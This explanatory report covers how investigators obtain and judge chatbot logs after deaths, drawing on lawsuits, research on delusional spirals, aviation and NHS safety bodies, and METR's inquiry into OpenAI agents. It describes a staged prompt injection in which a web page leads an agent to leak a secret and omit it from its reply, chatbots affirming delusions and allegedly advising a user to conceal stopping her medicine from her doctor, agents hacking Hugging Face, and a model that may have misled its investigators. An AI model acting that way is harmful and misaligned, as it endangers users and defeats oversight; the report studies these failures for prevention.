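A neutral reviewer has more time. Federal judges can appoint a special master, usually an experienced lawyer, to do this work, but the parties normally pay. The reviewer could read all of the woman's chats and give the husband only the relevant passages. A neutral reviewer also helps if the executor may be someone the user feared. While the two sides argue about what to release, they can set the chats aside unread, as prosecutors agreed to do with Heppner's documents until Rakoff ruled.

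Redaction is more useful if it replaces each name with a consistent label, such as "Friend A", so readers can still follow who did what. It can also fail through a simple mistake, such as covering text without deleting it. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, a former Trump campaign chairman, filed a document with black boxes over some passages, and reporters recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it.

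De-identification has been less reliable. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people with her surname. Two years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings. They found that for 99% of the records, someone who knew eight of a person's film ratings and their approximate dates could single out that person's record, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

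A chat usually reveals far more about its author than a film rating does, and AI has made it much easier to identify people from their data. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich led by Robin Staab found that GPT-4 could infer details such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy. The 20 million ChatGPT logs in the copyright case carry this risk too, although a court order restricts who can use them. A log connected to a widely reported death may be impossible to anonymize, because the events identify the user.

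In patent cases, experts often inspect a company's source code under supervision, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only limited extracts. A family could read a log in the same way. This might have suited Megan Garcia, who wanted to see her son's last messages, but it would not let a parent check a half-remembered sentence at home months later. If an expert is reading the log, the company should provide analysis software in the room.

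A sensible court order would start by setting a date range and appointing a neutral reviewer, then let either side ask for more. The reviewer should report how many chats they withheld and why, so that the husband knows how much he is missing.

### When the company cannot read the chats

All these methods work only if the company can open the log. Confidential computing may take that ability away. It isolates the program and its data in a protected area of a chip, so even the people who run the machine can't see them. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software, which lets users check what is running before they send anything.

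OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which sends the company only a narrow safety signal about a business customer's chats, uses a related approach. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the chats stay on the customer's own infrastructure or, in an option under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the chats, unless the customer chooses to share them. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception.

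If someone died after using an app built this way, a subpoena to OpenAI might produce only a few words about an alert. The family's preservation letter to the app's developer should therefore mention the encryption keys as well as the chats, because the chats can't be read without the keys.

A consumer chatbot company could go further and keep the only decryption key on the user's phone. If nobody could unlock the phone, the company could truthfully tell a judge that it had no way to produce readable logs. This would fully protect the dead user's privacy, but it would also prevent the victim's family from seeing the conversations.

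### Accountable disclosure in confidential AI

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, proposed a middle course in November. Their system, CORDE, keeps a user's data confidential by default but lets some of it out if the user can later see exactly what left. It works as follows:

1. The chatbot runs inside a protected area, and the service encrypts conversations before saving them elsewhere.
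2. When data needs to leave, the software writes a "declaration" containing the user's identity, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
3. A separate protected service, the ledger, records the declaration and confirms that it has done so.
4. Only then can the data go out. If the ledger doesn't confirm, the data stays inside.
5. The user can retrieve all the declarations. The ledger numbers them and signs the latest number, so a missing one leaves a visible gap.

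The researchers demonstrated an investigation with invented data. A user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and told it not to send the number to outside services. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction, and the agent followed it, sending the number to an outside address. Its reply to the user mentioned only the opening hours.

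The user found the leak in the declarations and sent the company a summary without the secret. The company then asked a second AI agent, inside the protected area, to read the saved conversation and report on it in at most 150 words. The report traced the leak to the web page and replaced the secret with a marker. The ledger recorded the report before the company received it, and the user could read the same text.

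The user raised the alarm here, but the company started the investigation. The company also sets the policy on investigations, and the design does not appear to require the user's permission. The investigating agent can read one conversation or all of a user's saved conversations. The main restraint on the company is that the user can see what the company received and the reason it gave.

In tests of the recording system across 723 tasks, declarations increased the average task time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached outside tools matched a declaration. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the system withheld the data. The ledger could record about 877 declarations a second, which the researchers estimate would support about 7,300 tasks running at once.

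The evidence for the investigation itself is much thinner, with only one staged example. The same model, Qwen3-32B, played both the agent that leaked the secret and the agent that investigated the leak. It also selected what to leave out of its report, since no separate software removed the secret. The investigating agent found the source of the problem but described the failure only as a "policy violation". A family suing a chatbot company would be unlikely to accept a short account of the chatbot's conduct written by the same chatbot. The design would let the company release the full conversation instead if it declared the disclosure first.

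CORDE also relies on a living user. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company will avoid misconduct that users could detect, but a dead user can't check the declarations. The paper does not provide for an heir, a court or a coroner to take the user's place. For the brother to take his sister's place, the company would need a way to verify his authority and give him access to the ledger without her login.

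Even then, users would have to trust the chip makers and whoever audits the software, and the design does not control what a recipient does with the data. The ledger also holds the key to the saved conversations, so if enough of its machines crashed at once, CORDE could not recover the service, and a dead user's chats might become permanently unreadable.

The system keeps each user's data separate by design, which protects privacy but limits what an investigation can find. An agent could examine the sister's chats from before and after the model update, but could not combine them with other users' chats to see whether the update had changed the model's replies to those users too.

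## Judging what a conversation record proves

Two sides in a lawsuit can quote the same conversation log accurately and still disagree about why someone died. Before interpreting the words, an investigator should check that the log is genuine and complete. The investigator should then establish which model and settings produced the replies, what the safety systems registered, and what else was happening in the person's life.

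### Whether the log is genuine and complete

A US federal judge will admit a log if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party offering it claims. This is a fairly low standard, and the jury can still decide the log is fake. The company can certify its own records in writing instead of sending a witness, and a qualified person can certify that a copy's hash matches the original's. A screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can change the words on a web page in their browser and take a screenshot of the result.

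The most convincing check is to compare the family's export with the company's copy, since neither side controls both. Even a genuine log does not prove who was typing. If the brother in the invented case sometimes used his sister's laptop, login records and the location of her phone may help to separate his messages from hers. Timestamps can also be misread, because companies often store them in Coordinated Universal Time. A message sent from California at 21:30 on 2 February would be logged at 05:30 on 3 February, and an investigator who missed this might think that somebody had used the account after the user died.

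It is harder to establish that a record is complete. Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied chat histories from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and they warn in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) that such logs often leave out part of a person's chatbot use. The user may have deleted chats, opened a second account or talked to another company's chatbot. ChatGPT also lets users edit a message or ask for a different reply, which splits the conversation into branches, and a printed transcript may show only one of them.

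Account records can reveal gaps in a chat log. If they show that the sister used ChatGPT for two hours on her last night but the log has nothing from those hours, she probably deleted a chat or used a temporary one. The investigator should record the gap and not treat it as evidence that nothing happened.

### Why a replay may give a different reply

The model's name is often missing from a family's copy of the conversation. Moore and colleagues could not identify the model used by nine of their 19 participants. An investigator cannot reliably identify the model by typing the user's last message into the chatbot again, because the reply may be quite different.

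An investigator who enters the same prompt again may not be able to reproduce the original reply. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and normally picks among the likely ones at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The original reply may also have depended on system instructions, saved memories or safety summaries that the investigator doesn't have. The company may also have changed or withdrawn the model.

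Test results can also depend on whether the model is reached through its website or its API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Half went through the ChatGPT website and half through the API, which most researchers use because it is easier to automate. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, and the website version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An expert witness who tested only through the API could therefore make GPT-4o look worse than it was for ordinary users and GPT-5 look better.

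Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API tests of GPT-5 with another researcher's tests from August. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. Each comparison used only 14 conversations, but a difference that large is a good reason to distrust a replay done months after a death.

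In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 passages from 18 people's real chat histories. They gave each model the original text up to one of the user's messages and scored its next reply. GPT-4o produced delusion-linked replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked passages for their harmful replies. Missing memories, different system instructions or a different version of the model may explain the rest. A safer reply on replay therefore does not prove that someone faked the original.

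The amount of earlier conversation also changes the result. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A replay that uses only the last few messages may make the chatbot look safer than it was.

If the company still has the exact model and all its inputs, an expert should run the exchange many times. Suppose a harmful reply appears in 12 of 200 runs, or 6%. Someone who raised the subject 20 times would have a 71% chance of getting at least one such reply (1 − 0.94²⁰), if each time were independent. If no harmful reply appears in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Even a good replay tests only the chatbot's side, since nobody can know how the dead user would have answered a different reply.

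### What a safety flag proves

To prove that an employee knew about a flagged message, a family needs a reviewer's note or a record of someone opening the chat. The family also needs the date of the flag, because a company can run a new detection system over old conversations.

According to Fortune (2025), the complaint by Adam Raine's parents alleges that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. If they did so while Adam was alive, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had no way to notice the danger. But the number alone would not show that anyone at the company had read his messages.

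Automated labels can also be wrong. In the donated histories, an AI model labelled 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and Moore and colleagues read them and confirmed 69. They confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages labelled as expressing violent thoughts. They did not read all the other messages to check for ones the model had missed. A company's own system may be better or worse, so an investigator should read the flagged messages and some unflagged ones before relying on a count.

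### The rest of the person's life

The established way to reconstruct a suicide is a psychological autopsy. Edwin Shneidman, Norman Farberow and Robert Litman developed it in Los Angeles in the late 1950s, when the coroner wanted help with deaths that might have been suicides or accidents. An investigator interviews relatives, friends and doctors, and reads medical, work and school records to work out what the person was thinking and going through before they died.

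A chat log can correct some of the method's weaknesses. Relatives describe events months later, when they know the outcome and may blame themselves or someone else, whereas the user wrote the log at the time. But people also joke, exaggerate and role-play with chatbots, and they leave things out. The sister might never have mentioned in her chats that she had stopped taking a medicine or was about to lose her home.

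*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the choice of informant matters. It analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user. About 55% of the users' reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the second-hand reports. Much of that gap is probably due to the survey, since the form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. It did ask whether the person had become isolated, and the two groups' reports of isolation differed by 54 percentage points. The groups were also describing different people, so the study can't show which kind of informant was more accurate.

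An investigator should therefore ask everyone they interview the same direct questions, preferably before those people read the chats. A mother who has just read a disturbing conversation may start to remember that month differently.

Psychological autopsies are better at finding risk factors across many deaths than at proving the cause of one. In a 2003 review led by Jonathan Cavanagh, studies with a comparison group found mental disorders in about 90% of people who had died by suicide and 27% of the people they were compared with. Critics such as Heidi Hjelmeland doubt that anyone can reliably diagnose a dead person from interviews with other people. Similar doubts apply to diagnosing someone from their chats.

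### The dispute over Adam Raine's full history

Adam's parents quote passages in which, they allege, ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, also alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam". Edelson, the family's law firm, says that shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide.

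OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI also claimed he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

| Claim | What it would establish if true | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT coached Adam | Its safeguards failed in those exchanges | Whether he would have lived if it had replied differently |
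| OpenAI dropped the refusal rule | The company made a choice that may have allowed those replies | Whether the old rule would have stopped them |
| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | Its safeguards worked some of the time | When it did so, and what else it told him |
| He had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT | He was already at risk | Whether ChatGPT increased the risk |

All four claims could be true. According to Fortune, even the family accepts in its complaint that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources. Causation depends on what would have happened if ChatGPT had behaved differently, and the log records only what did happen. In California, the family generally has to prove that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, not that it was the only cause. His earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat the claim, although they make it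 harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed. They might also have been a reason for the chatbot to take more care.

The competing totals are less informative than they look. The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. But a reply that gives a suicide helpline number also mentions suicide, so the second figure includes some of the chatbot's better replies. OpenAI's total, in turn, could include replies that recommended a helpline and then continued with something harmful.

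A fairer method would be to list, in date order, every time Adam expressed suicidal thoughts and how ChatGPT replied. That would show whether the referrals stopped towards the end or continued alongside the replies his parents object to. Federal evidence rules, and similar ones in California, let a party add the rest of a statement when fairness requires it. These rules can restore a missing paragraph, but a jury can't absorb months of conversation that way, so each side will need a summary that the other can check.

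### An excerpt and a full log

The invented case shows how an accurate excerpt can mislead. Suppose the sister wrote 100 messages claiming that her neighbour was spying on her. The husband's lawyer quotes one reply from the last week of her life, in which the chatbot told her, "You're right, she is watching you." The company responds that its chatbot questioned the belief 35 times. Someone then reads all 100 replies.

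| Period | Messages about spying | Replies that agreed | Replies that questioned the belief | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model update | 40 | 4 | 26 | 10 |
| After the model update | 60 | 39 | 9 | 12 |

The husband's quotation suggests that the chatbot gave her the idea, but the full log shows that she raised it herself in her first week and that the chatbot usually questioned it. The company's total is correct, but 26 of the 35 replies came before the update. After the update, the chatbot agreed with her 65% of the time, up from 10%. Only the full log supports the conclusion that the chatbot reinforced a belief she already had, mostly in the final weeks.

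It still doesn't prove that the update was responsible. She may have begun by asking whether the neighbour was spying and later stated it as a fact, which is easier for a chatbot to agree with. An investigator could compare similarly worded messages from the two periods, then look for the same change in other users' chats. The chats she deleted 12 days before her death could also alter the totals.

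### Bowen Wan and a more traceable cause

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine. Their lawyers reportedly reviewed more than 270,000 logged messages, about two-thirds as many as in all 19 histories in Moore's study combined.

With that many messages, either side can find plenty to quote. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, a complaint could quote 270 of them, and if one in 100 contained sensible advice, the company could quote 2,700. An investigator doesn't need to read every message with equal care. They could read everything from the weeks when Wan was reducing her medicine, search the rest for mentions of epilepsy and the drug, and take a random sample to learn what her ordinary conversations were like.

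The complaint, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes it, gives dates for most of the alleged steps:

- On 16 January 2026, GPT-4o began a plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days. Wan was worried that the drug affected her speech and had job interviews to prepare for.
- Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, the chatbot advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test, and it praised her decision.
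- She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.
- Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre, compared with the laboratory's stated range of 3 to 14.

This chain is easier to test than a claim that a chatbot deepened someone's despair. The log can confirm what the chatbot advised, pharmacy records and the blood result can suggest whether she followed the advice, and her doctor can explain what an honest answer on 29 January would have changed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' argument that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

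There are still gaps in the evidence. People who take their medicine can also die suddenly from epilepsy, and drug levels can change after death. Wan might have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. The plan's length is not obviously wrong, since the drug's US label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. But the label does not make it safe to stop treatment without telling a doctor, so the alleged advice to hide the plan may be the most important part of the case. If Wan had told her doctor, the doctor could have intervened two weeks before she died.

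OpenAI told The New York Times that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after her death. An expert testing the advice would need OpenAI to provide the old model and its settings.

### What studies of donated histories have found

Moore and colleagues collected their 19 histories from volunteers, a support group called the Human Line Project, and people journalists had interviewed. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team read samples and drew up 28 codes, or labels, for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. An AI model then scored each message from 0 to 10 for every relevant code, using the three messages before it as context.

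To test the AI model's labels, people coded 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.566. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, kappa was only 0.08, little better than guessing. The method is useful for finding patterns in a very large log, but a person should check any message that a court will rely on.

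The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in about 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and express more affection.

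*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's chat histories to study the direction of influence between user and chatbot. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will endorse a delusion, and this effect fades by a fixed proportion with every turn. A version of the model in which influence ran in both directions fitted the conversations far better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user.

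Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect lost half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, which had a half-life of about 2.5 turns. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

This is better evidence than a few striking quotations, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Their test shows that chatbot messages help predict what the user writes next, even after allowing for what the user wrote before. Something outside the log, such as several nights without sleep, could affect both the chatbot's messages and the user's. The labels also record what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment would give stronger evidence, but encouraging delusions in volunteers would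 be unethical.

### Why harmful cases cannot give a rate

All these histories came from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, still had their logs and were willing to share them. Court cases are also a selected sample, since families sue when someone has died and they have found something alarming. Such cases can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a dangerous reply, but not how often it gives one or how many users come to harm.

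Suppose researchers collect 20 logs from people who died and find heavy flattery in 15. If chatbots also heavily flatter 75% of similar users who come to no harm, flattery is no more common among those who died. If they flatter only 25% of unharmed users, the odds of finding flattery are nine times as high in the logs of those who died, which would be a strong reason to investigate. The researchers still could not calculate a flattered user's risk of death, because they chose how many deaths to include. They would need to know how many people used the chatbot in this way and how many of them died. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, and they caution that several of their codes also describe harmless conversations.

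Counting news reports doesn't solve the problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents doesn't separate how often people report harm, how widely they use a system and how dangerous each use is. In one public database, they found two entries for 2024 about chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and 12 for 2025. Some entries covered many cases, so the number of cases for 2025 could be anywhere from 10,014 to 110,025.

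They then estimated the totals for US users from other sources, including OpenAI's published share of users who show signs of suicidal planning. Conversations with poor replies rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with poor replies fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots perform like ChatGPT and relies on OpenAI's own grading of ChatGPT's replies. It also can't show how many people died after receiving a poor reply.

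## Access for independent safety investigators

Chatbot companies hold most of the data that could show whether a few alarming logs are part of a larger problem. Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident reports cannot capture a harm as private as self-harm linked to a chatbot, so analysts also need surveys and data from providers. Using only public sources, they estimated that the share of poor replies was falling as use grew, but that conclusion had a weight of only 58.6% in their model. An independent safety investigation could seek the missing data, but neither the United States nor Britain seems to have a body that can demand it for chatbots in general.

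### Why prevention takes more than one case

A lawsuit is about whether a company owes something to a family, and it ends when a court decides or the two sides settle. A prosecution is about whether someone committed a crime. Safety investigators look for changes that would prevent the next death, so they can pursue causes for which nobody is legally responsible. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case saw only the flagged chat, not the months of conversation before it. That may not be negligence, but the company could probably fix it quickly.

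One log rarely shows which causes are common, so investigators need logs from several cases. Logs from near misses, events that could have led to a death but did not, are also important. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their descent. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

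In 1976 NASA began a confidential reporting system for the whole aviation industry. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before sharing their reports.

Logs from near misses can also show what helped. The log of someone who died can't show which reply would have changed their mind. But if another person in similar danger read a reply, closed the app and phoned a sister, investigators can test whether similar replies help in other cases.

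Near misses are harder to recognise in chatbot logs than in aviation. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but a chatbot company may not know whether a user who stopped writing is safe, has died or has switched to another chatbot. An investigator could start with flagged chats whose users came back on later days, since those people probably survived the immediate danger.

### How US aviation investigators obtain and protect evidence

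The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States. Federal law lets its investigators enter a crash site and examine wreckage and records. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies. But if the attorney general decides, after consulting the board's chair, that the crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead.

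The board invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to supply technical experts as "parties" to the investigation. It excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. This keeps litigation out of the investigation, but it also excludes the families. They have a right to be briefed before the public, and they can attend the board's hearings.

Cockpit recordings get special protection. The board can't release the audio to the public, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Someone suing the airline can get the recording or unpublished parts of the transcript only if a judge examines them privately and decides the person could not otherwise have a fair trial. The judge must then limit who can hear or read them. Pilots' unions have long defended such limits as a fair exchange for being recorded at work.

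The law also bars the use of any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Under the board's regulations, the bar covers the report containing its conclusions but not its investigators' factual reports, which litigants can use. A widow can therefore rely on the investigators' measurements of the wreckage, but she needs her own expert to explain what caused the crash.

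Aviation investigators can also lose evidence to deletion. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event. That May, Congress passed a law requiring airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours.

### England's safe space

The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) to investigate risks to patients in England. HSSIB can investigate any incident that has or may have implications for patient safety, even if no one has died. It chooses its subjects, so it can examine one problem across several hospitals. Its investigators can require people to answer questions and hand over documents, but under the Act they must not assess blame or liability.

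Material that HSSIB holds for an investigation is protected in a "safe space" unless it is already public. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime. HSSIB may disclose what someone needs to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, a family or coroner who wants protected material generally has to apply to the High Court. The court weighs the interests of justice against the risk that disclosure will make people speak less freely to future investigators and harm patient safety. The final report is inadmissible in most legal and disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court allows it.

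While Parliament was considering the plan, Action against Medical Accidents, a British charity, objected that a safe space could hide information from patients and families. For example, a nurse might tell an investigator something about a child's death that the parents never learn. Supporters answer that the nurse might otherwise have said nothing. Both may be right, and the protection's effect on candour is hard to measure because nobody knows what people would have withheld without it.

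The protection covers HSSIB's copy of a document, not the hospital's original, so parents can still ask the hospital for their child's notes. A separate programme in England investigates certain deaths and brain injuries around birth. It has no safe space and gives its report to the family.

### What would carry over to chatbots

An investigator of deaths involving chatbots would need the same power to demand evidence that the aviation board has. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the investigator would face the same obstacle as the FTC in getting the messages themselves, so Congress would need to write an exception.

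The limits on using an investigator's conclusions in court would also transfer well to AI investigations. Company engineers may speak more openly if the family's lawyers can't quote the final report to a jury. The family could still use the log and call its own experts.

The rule on cockpit recordings fits chatbot cases much less well. A cockpit recorder captures professionals at work, and the law protects them from having their last words broadcast. In a chatbot case, the professionals are the company's engineers and reviewers, but the log contains a user's private words. The protection should therefore cover what staff tell the investigator, not the conversation. An investigator also shouldn't have to publish every relevant passage, as the NTSB does with cockpit transcripts, because a summary may be enough.

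The party system would be weaker too. After a plane crash, the airline, the aircraft maker and the pilots' union often have different interests, so each has a reason to challenge the others. With a chatbot, a single company may have trained the model, run the service, stored the log and reviewed the flag, so the investigator would need their own engineers to check what the company's experts said. There are also too many worrying conversations to investigate each one, so HSSIB's practice of choosing a few subjects is a better guide than aviation.

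Families have an even stronger objection to secrecy when the company controls the whole record. The husband in the invented case would be right to protest if the company gave the log to an investigator and then told him it was now protected. England avoids this by leaving the original record outside the safe space, and a law on chatbots could do the same for flags, reviewers' notes and staff messages.

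Some information would still be unavailable to him. If the reviewer told an investigator that she had closed the flag because she had 200 more to read before lunch, he might see the closed flag but not her explanation. He could question her under oath in his own lawsuit, but by then a company lawyer would probably have prepared her. The investigator could at least report, without naming her, that reviewers had too little time.

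### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors are features of the AI that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear request or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use that term for faults visible in the output, without assuming that the AI thinks like a person.

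The framework is meant for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, but most of it suits a chatbot. In the invented case, training that rewarded agreeable replies would be a system factor, and a web page about hidden cameras would be a contextual factor. Treating the sister's repeated suspicion as fact would be an error of understanding by the chatbot. The company would fix the system factor by changing the training and the contextual factor by changing how the chatbot uses web pages, so it matters which one the records support.

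The table sets out the information that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep or provide, with its likely use after a death.

| Information | Why an investigator needs it | When the company should provide it |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages, system instructions and the chatbot's replies | To see what the model received and what it wrote | Redacted in the first report, in full on request |
| Reasoning text | To look for false assumptions and signs that the model recognised danger | On request if sensitive |
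| Inputs and outputs of filters and other software around the model | To find out whether a safeguard failed or never ran | On request if sensitive |
| Times, locations, and anonymised user and session identifiers | To put events in order and link related chats | On request |
| Exact model version and settings | To group cases involving the same system and to replay the exchange | In the first report if not sensitive |
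| Training methods, test results and a log of changes | To check whether an update introduced the problem | Public documents in the first report, the rest on request |
| Web searches and other tools, with results and errors | To see what outside information shaped the reply | Basic details in the first report, the full record on request |
| Access to the model and its surrounding software | To test explanations under the original conditions | In severe cases, through a secure programme |

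The reasoning text can be evidence of all three kinds of cause, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. An investigator should therefore check it against the replies and, where possible, tests of the same model.

A security flaw found in 2025 shows why a general description of an incident is not enough. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders couldn't tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. They also couldn't judge whether the repair dealt with the cause. A family that receives only a company's summary of a chatbot's failure has much the same problem.

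The framework covers decisions made by people in less detail. Sidhu and colleagues would add records of who approved changes and how staff escalated concerns. They also want logs that reveal any tampering. An investigator shouldn't rely entirely on the company's automatic flags. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

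*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* leaves open several questions that would affect an investigation of deaths, including what separates an incident from a near miss and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Suppose an update makes a chatbot's replies worse for 1,000 vulnerable users, two of whom die. An investigator who treats this as a single incident will look at how the company tested the update, and may learn more about preventing the next incident than one who treats it as two incidents and looks closely at two lives.

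Sidhu and colleagues also do not resolve the conflict between detailed monitoring and privacy. It is particularly difficult for near misses, because the investigator would be reading about living people who may not know about the investigation. Supervised reading and narrow date ranges would reduce the intrusion, and an investigator might also ask some of those users for permission. Those users could also explain what helped them, which an investigator cannot reliably learn from a log.

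### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. The case is a useful test of how much access a company will grant voluntarily, although it did not involve a death or a user's private chats. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in unusual detail.

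METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

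The investigators read records that OpenAI selected and supplied. They had about 285 transcripts of agents at work for the first two visits, and OpenAI provided a larger set for the third, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after two days as planned, they would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts. All the transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning text. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

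METR's investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found mistakes in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI set the date range for the transcripts. According to METR, it ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave a narrower range, 7 to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's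 planned fixes were adequate. An inquiry into prevention would need to answer most of the excluded questions.

OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR also edited its report for emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI.

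METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them except what the report notes. But it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. This is a serious weakness, and an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have it because they wouldn't depend on invitations.

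Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, an internet forum, disagreed about how much the arrangement was worth. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another accepted that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice.

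Some restrictions are normal in this kind of work. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that confidentiality and publication terms govern its work with outside testers, and that outside assessment offers "additional protections against self-confirmation". METR's report still gave the public much more than OpenAI's account alone would have.

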